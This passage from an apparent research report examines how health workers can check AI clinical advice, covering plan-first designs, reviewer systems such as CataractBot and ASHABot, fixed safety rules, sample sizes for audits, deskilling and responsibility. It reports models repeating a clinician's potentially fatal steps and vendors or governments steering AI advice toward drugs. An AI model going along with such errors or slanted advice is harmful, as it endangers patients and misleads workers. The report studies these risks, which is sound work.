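If each worker prescribed one extra antibiotic a month, the increase would be invisible in any one worker's records but would stand out in the pooled records within a month. Prescribing also varies with the seasons, so an analyst would want to compare these workers with others who used a different AI or none. If the AI had steered workers from the first day, there would be no earlier period with the same tool for comparison. And if the reports recorded only "antibiotic", they would not show that a company was switching patients from a cheap brand to its own.

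An ordinary supervisor would probably see too few cases to notice a pattern. One who reviewed a twentieth of ten workers' records would find seven or eight of these prescriptions among about 250 records in a year, and might attribute each to the individual worker's habits. Disagreement between supervisors would be more informative. If some checked the records against a printed guideline and rejected the antibiotics, while others asked the same AI and approved them, the difference would suggest a problem with the AI, but someone would have to compare their reports to notice it.

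Pooled data also protects patients only if it reaches someone who wants to stop the manipulation. Practice Fusion had the records of thousands of practices, and five months after the alert went live it found a general shift towards extended-release opioids. It presented that shift to the opioid maker as a result of the programme.

When a government steers the advice, supervisors and official reports may also fail to protect patients. Supervisors at a Brazilian clinic could have checked TrateCov's advice with the health ministry, but the ministry had written that advice. The people who exposed the form did not need clinic records or the ministry's permission because they could enter the symptoms themselves.

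## Which arrangements make the human check work better?

Requiring health workers to write down a plan before they see the AI's advice needs few resources and has some experimental support, but no trial appears to have shown that it helps them reject harmful advice in a clinic. Review by a second person can catch errors the worker misses, but only if the reviewer has time and sees the answers that need checking. At an eye hospital in Bangalore, staff checked nearly every medical answer a chatbot gave. In rural Rajasthan, busy supervisors settled only 19 of the 264 questions a similar chatbot passed to them.

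### Writing the plan first

A worker who has to enter a diagnosis and treatment before seeing the AI's advice can compare the two. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes research in which these steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three versions failed in a study of predicting violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who were less inclined to think hard. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that stricter steps tend to improve decisions but make the software less pleasant to use. A worker with many patients waiting might type anything to reach the next screen.

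Committing to an answer first can also make doctors benefit less from the AI when it is right. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave written cases to 70 American doctors. Some saw the AI's opinion at the start of each case, and others gave their own answers first. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average and the others 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher, perhaps because the others stuck to their first answers. The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors did with its help, so most of its advice was presumably good, and the trial can't show how well committing first protects against bad advice.

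Time pressure may weaken the human check. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, once alone and once with an AI. Seeing the AI's figure shifted their estimates towards it, and the shift was larger when they were short of time.

Another problem is that an AI shown the worker's plan may repeat the worker's mistakes. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently, but it seemed to draw on the doctors' answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 published hospital cases. The models were given notes from an imaginary clinician who had missed the diagnosis and proposed unsuitable next steps. On average, they repeated 32% of the steps that experts thought could kill the patient.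 GPT-4o, the model that Penda's tool used, repeated 78%.

A programme could avoid much of this by saving the worker's plan but sending the AI only the history, examination and test results at first. The software could then show where the plan and the AI's independent advice differ. But this also withholds good plans, which help the AI. When Lopez and colleagues supplied an expert's reasoning instead, the models included the correct diagnosis about 20 percentage points more often, although some of this gain came from copying the expert.

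Lopez and colleagues also ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%. Twenty runs would raise the cost of advice in the Nairobi trial from about four US cents per patient to about 80, and the filter might discard a good suggestion that the model makes only occasionally. Telling the model that the clinician is unsure is cheaper and restored much of the lost accuracy in the three models they tried.

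### Alerts, guidelines and fixed rules

With a severity threshold, like the one behind Penda's red alerts, the AI interrupts the worker only when it rates a problem as serious. This saves time and may stop workers from dismissing alerts out of habit, but workers may also take the absence of an alert as approval. The Nairobi studies compared clinicians with and without alerts, so they don't show whether a higher or lower threshold would have been better. A programme could test this by using different thresholds in different clinics, provided that doctors also reviewed visits without alerts.

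Developers can also have a chatbot search approved documents and answer only from what it finds. The George Institute's *Building AI Solutions Based on Essential Needs, Not Just Hype* describes a chatbot for ASHAs designed to answer only from Indian guidelines. Its developers first asked ASHAs to sort 120 printed questions by how often they came up. When the developers tested a typed version, the ASHAs preferred to speak their questions.

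Showing the relevant passage beside the answer gives the worker something to check the answer against, but checking has to be easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A table of doses by body weight would probably meet that condition, unlike a link to a 60-page guideline. Explanations that reveal little about whether the advice is right may not help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove this effect.

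For the most dangerous situations, a programme can use fixed rules that do not depend on the LLM. Simple software could check for a blood oxygen reading below 90%, or a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, and require a referral or a call to a supervisor whatever the LLM recommends. An error in the LLM, or tampering by a company, could not switch the rule off. With the rule-based tool in Tanzania, workers referred far more of the children with low oxygen, though far from all.

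Rules cover only the situations that someone has foreseen. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that the rule-based software Penda used before its LLM struggled with the variety of cases clinicians saw each day. A rule also can't respond to a danger sign that nobody recorded. If a rule triggers too often, workers have a reason not to record the sign, so the list of signs that trigger rules should be short.

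### Review by a second person

Two Indian chatbots built on the same open-source software show how much depends on who reviews the answers and which answers they see.

| | CataractBot | ASHABot |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Surgery patients and their relatives | ASHAs |
| Who reviews | 5 doctors and 2 patient coordinators | 15 auxiliary nurse-midwives |
| What they review | The bot's medical and practical answers | Only questions the bot can't answer |
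| Share completed | About 99% of medical questions | 19 of 264 questions (7%) |
| Average wait | 2 hours 40 minutes | 59 hours |

CataractBot answers questions about cataract surgery on WhatsApp. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 weeks of its use at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, where 318 people sent 1,992 messages. The bot searches hospital-approved material and replies in about nine seconds, marking the answer as unverified. If the material doesn't cover the question, the bot replies that it doesn't know.

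For a medical question, the patient's surgeon then receives the exchange and can approve the answer, reject it or pass it to a coordinator. If the surgeon approves it, the bot tells the patient that a doctor has verified the answer. If the surgeon rejects it, the bot asks the patient to wait, the surgeon types a correction, and the bot merges the correction into a new answer. The surgeon doesn't see the new answer, but the researchers checked 60 of these answers and the bot had included the correction properly in all of them. If the surgeon doesn't respond within three hours, the question also goes to a second doctor.

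The doctors accepted about 85% of the medical answers as accurate and complete. Two thirds of their corrections added information, and only 8% fixed a factual error. A senior surgeon decided which corrected answers to add to the approved material. As that material grew, the share of all answers that staff accepted rose from 66% in the first four weeks to 85% in the last four.

Patients had the unverified answer for more than two and a half hours, on average, before a staff member checked it. That delay is probably acceptable for a question about washing one's hair but not for one about sudden loss of sight. In an earlier pilot, *CataractBot* (2024), patients and relatives said they trusted the system because doctors and coordinators checked its answers. They might also trust answers that nobody has checked yet.

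Reviewers can also disagree with one another. One doctor approved an answer saying a patient could wash their hair ten days after surgery, but another changed it to two weeks. Both versions entered the approved material, so the bot sometimes gave one, sometimes the other and sometimes "10-14 days", and the doctors kept correcting it to suit their own preferences. Nobody planted errors to see whether the doctors would notice, so the 85% approval rate is weak evidence that they checked carefully and doesn't show how many mistakes they approved.

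*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2025) adapted the system for ASHAs. The reviewers were auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs and have 18 months of training. To spare them work, ASHABot answers the ASHA directly when its approved material covers the question, and sends the nurse-midwives only the questions it can't answer. It waits for at least three relevant replies, then sends the ASHA the most common answer. If there is a tie or too few replies, it asks more nurse-midwives.

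The nurse-midwives rarely sent that many replies. During 107 days in Rajasthan, 20 ASHAs asked 1,612 clinical questions, and the bot couldn't answer 264 of them. It sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 requests for help, but they agreed to only 22% and provided about two replies per question. By the time a combined answer arrived, the ASHA had usually found one elsewhere.

Some nurse-midwives told Ramjee and colleagues that the work brought them no reward and that some questions were too basic. Others ignored questions they couldn't answer because they didn't want a record of what they didn't know. Some questions had no safe general answer. For example, how long a pregnant woman can walk depends on her pregnancy, but the bot gave the nurse-midwives no way to ask for details.

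Even a faster version would have missed the more dangerous errors, because the nurse-midwives never saw the bot's confident but wrong answers. Before the launch, field staff tested the bot with 374 questions. It answered 299, nine of them (3%) inaccurately. Three of those nine errors occurred because government-approved documents were inconsistent, for instance about doses. At a 3% error rate, about 40 of the 1,348 answers the bot gave ASHAs without review would have been wrong.

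The ASHAs were unlikely to catch many of these. They checked the bot's answers less as their trust in it grew, and they said they would be more inclined to believe the bot than a nurse-midwife if the two disagreed. One ASHA, who had accidentally swapped two babies' vaccines, asked the bot about it and was relieved to read that she could give the missed vaccine the following month. She said she would otherwise have kept visiting the babies to make sure they were well, so the advice, though it may have been right, replaced those visits.

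It would be safer to send reviewers a small random sample of the bot's confident answers, along with every answer about certain drugs and danger signs. Ramjee and colleagues suggest limiting how many questions each expert receives per day and letting ASHAs rephrase unclear questions before the bot forwards them. Payment may help too, though they are unsure whether a programme could sustain it.

The trial also had advantages that an ordinary programme may lack, since a field worker phoned participants regularly and a partner organisation paid for their mobile data. The bot was called ASHA Saheli on WhatsApp, so it was probably the chatbot that ASHAs knew about but had not recently used in a later study by Sehgal and colleagues.

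### How a programme can measure its own filter

To calculate its follow rates, a programme needs to record the worker's plan before the advice, the advice itself and the final plan for each consultation. Doctors can then review a random sample. They should judge whether each recommendation was helpful or harmful before they see what the worker did, so that the worker's choice doesn't influence them. They should also record whether a harmful recommendation repeated an error in the first plan. The published results from Nairobi don't report these cases separately. A second doctor should rate some of the same cases to show how far the results depend on the reviewer.

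The programme should calculate separate rates for advice to give a drug, withhold a drug, order a test or refer the patient. In Kano, workers showed better judgement about medicines than about tests, but this difference was not visible in the low overall selectivity. A programme with only the overall figure might have trained workers on the wrong problem.

Harmful advice is uncommon, so doctors have to read many records to find enough of it. Suppose that 5% of recommendations are harmful and a programme wants to estimate the harmful follow rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula is:

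*n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²*

Here *n* is the number of harmful recommendations needed, *p* is the expected follow rate and *d* is the margin of error. If nobody knows the follow rate, 50% is the cautious assumption because it gives the largest sample. This gives 3.84 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01, or about 96.04, which rounds up to 97. Since one recommendation in 20 is harmful, doctors would have to review about 97 ÷ 0.05 = 1,940 recommendations.

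| Margin of error | Harmful recommendations needed | Recommendations to review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points either way | 43 | 860 |
| 10 points either way | 97 | 1,940 |
| 5 points either way | 385 | 7,700 |

At ten minutes each, 1,940 reviews would take one doctor about eight working weeks. Agweyu and colleagues found 115 harmful replies among 1,469 consultations. By the same formula, an estimate based on those 115 replies would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

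The formula assumes that decisions are independent, but decisions by the same worker tend to be similar. If each worker contributes five harmful recommendations and the correlation between them is 0.1, the sample has to be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 times as large. That means 136 harmful recommendations and 2,720 reviews. Estimating separate rates for drugs and referrals would require a sample of this size for each.

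Test cases with planted errors need far less reviewing. If 20 workers each judge five harmful recommendations, the programme gets 100 judgments of harmful advice without having to search through 1,900 other recommendations. Most of the advice in the test should be right, because workers who expect errors will check more carefully than usual.

Such tests should use invented patients and run in a separate training screen, so that no planted advice can enter a real patient's record. Workers should agree beforehand to take tests in which some advice is wrong, and someone should correct every error before they go back to work. The scores shouldn't affect their pay. Workers may still be more careful in a test than in a busy clinic, so the programme should compare the results with the follow rate from real consultations. If workers catch most planted errors but few real ones, the test is too easy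 or the clinic is too rushed.

### Can workers lose the skill to check?

A worker who relies on an AI for years may become less able to notice its mistakes or to manage without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. As Sánchez describes, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

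Other changes could explain the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

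van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the procedure. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails, so they recommend regular practice with it switched off and separate audits of work with and without it. In a published reply to their critics, Budzyń and colleagues called their own study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

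A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using it, but the gain did not clearly last.

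Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using the AI. Their trial was also too small to rule out a modest effect, especially since some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase.

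None of these studies included community health workers, and finding a growth on a screen is very different from asking a mother about her child's illness. Some evidence from outside medicine bears more directly on the worry about learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students whose homework scores rose after they adopted AI while their closed-book exam scores fell. But ASHAs with little training may learn from a chatbot. One told Ramjee and colleagues that she could answer more questions in her monthly training sessions after using it.

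An inexpensive way to watch for a decline in workers' own skills is to have doctors rate a sample of the plans that workers write before seeing the AI's advice. If the ratings fall from one review to the next, every few months, that would be a warning. But a worker who knows that advice is coming may put less effort into the first plan, so the programme should also schedule some sessions without the AI. In rural areas, network outages will sometimes make the AI unavailable in other sessions too.

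### Who answers for a mistake?

Official guidelines generally keep a person in charge. The World Health Organization's non-binding 2021 guidance on AI ethics in health recommends that people remain in control of medical decisions. The organisation has also called for local evaluation in real conditions before large-scale use, according to Agweyu and colleagues. India's 2020 telemedicine guidelines allow a doctor to use AI for support but forbid the AI to counsel patients or prescribe. They are addressed to doctors, so they offer little guidance on how far an ASHA may rely on a chatbot.

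As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

Many community health workers, including ASHAs, have too little training and authority to meet that standard. Managers can blame an ASHA for following wrong advice or for rejecting advice that turns out to be right. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London told Science Media Centre Spain that a clinician who might have to defend overruling an AI could find it less risky to agree with it. Holding health workers formally responsible could therefore weaken the human check while protecting the company that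 built the tool and the organisation that chose it.

Freeing workers from all responsibility would give them less reason to check the AI's advice. It seems fairer to hold a worker responsible for what she can control, such as examining the patient, recording the findings honestly and following a referral rule. The programme should be responsible for choosing the tool, monitoring it and giving workers enough time and someone to call. The developer should be responsible for faults in the AI that a worker could not reasonably detect.

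Monitoring can discourage honesty if workers think it will count against them. One ASHA told Ramjee and colleagues that she hadn't asked the bot about domestic violence because she feared someone could trace the question to her. If managers use the records of first plans to punish mistakes, workers may wait for the AI's advice, perhaps on a colleague's phone, before writing anything down. The programme would then lose both the independent first opinion and its way of measuring whether workers catch harmful advice.
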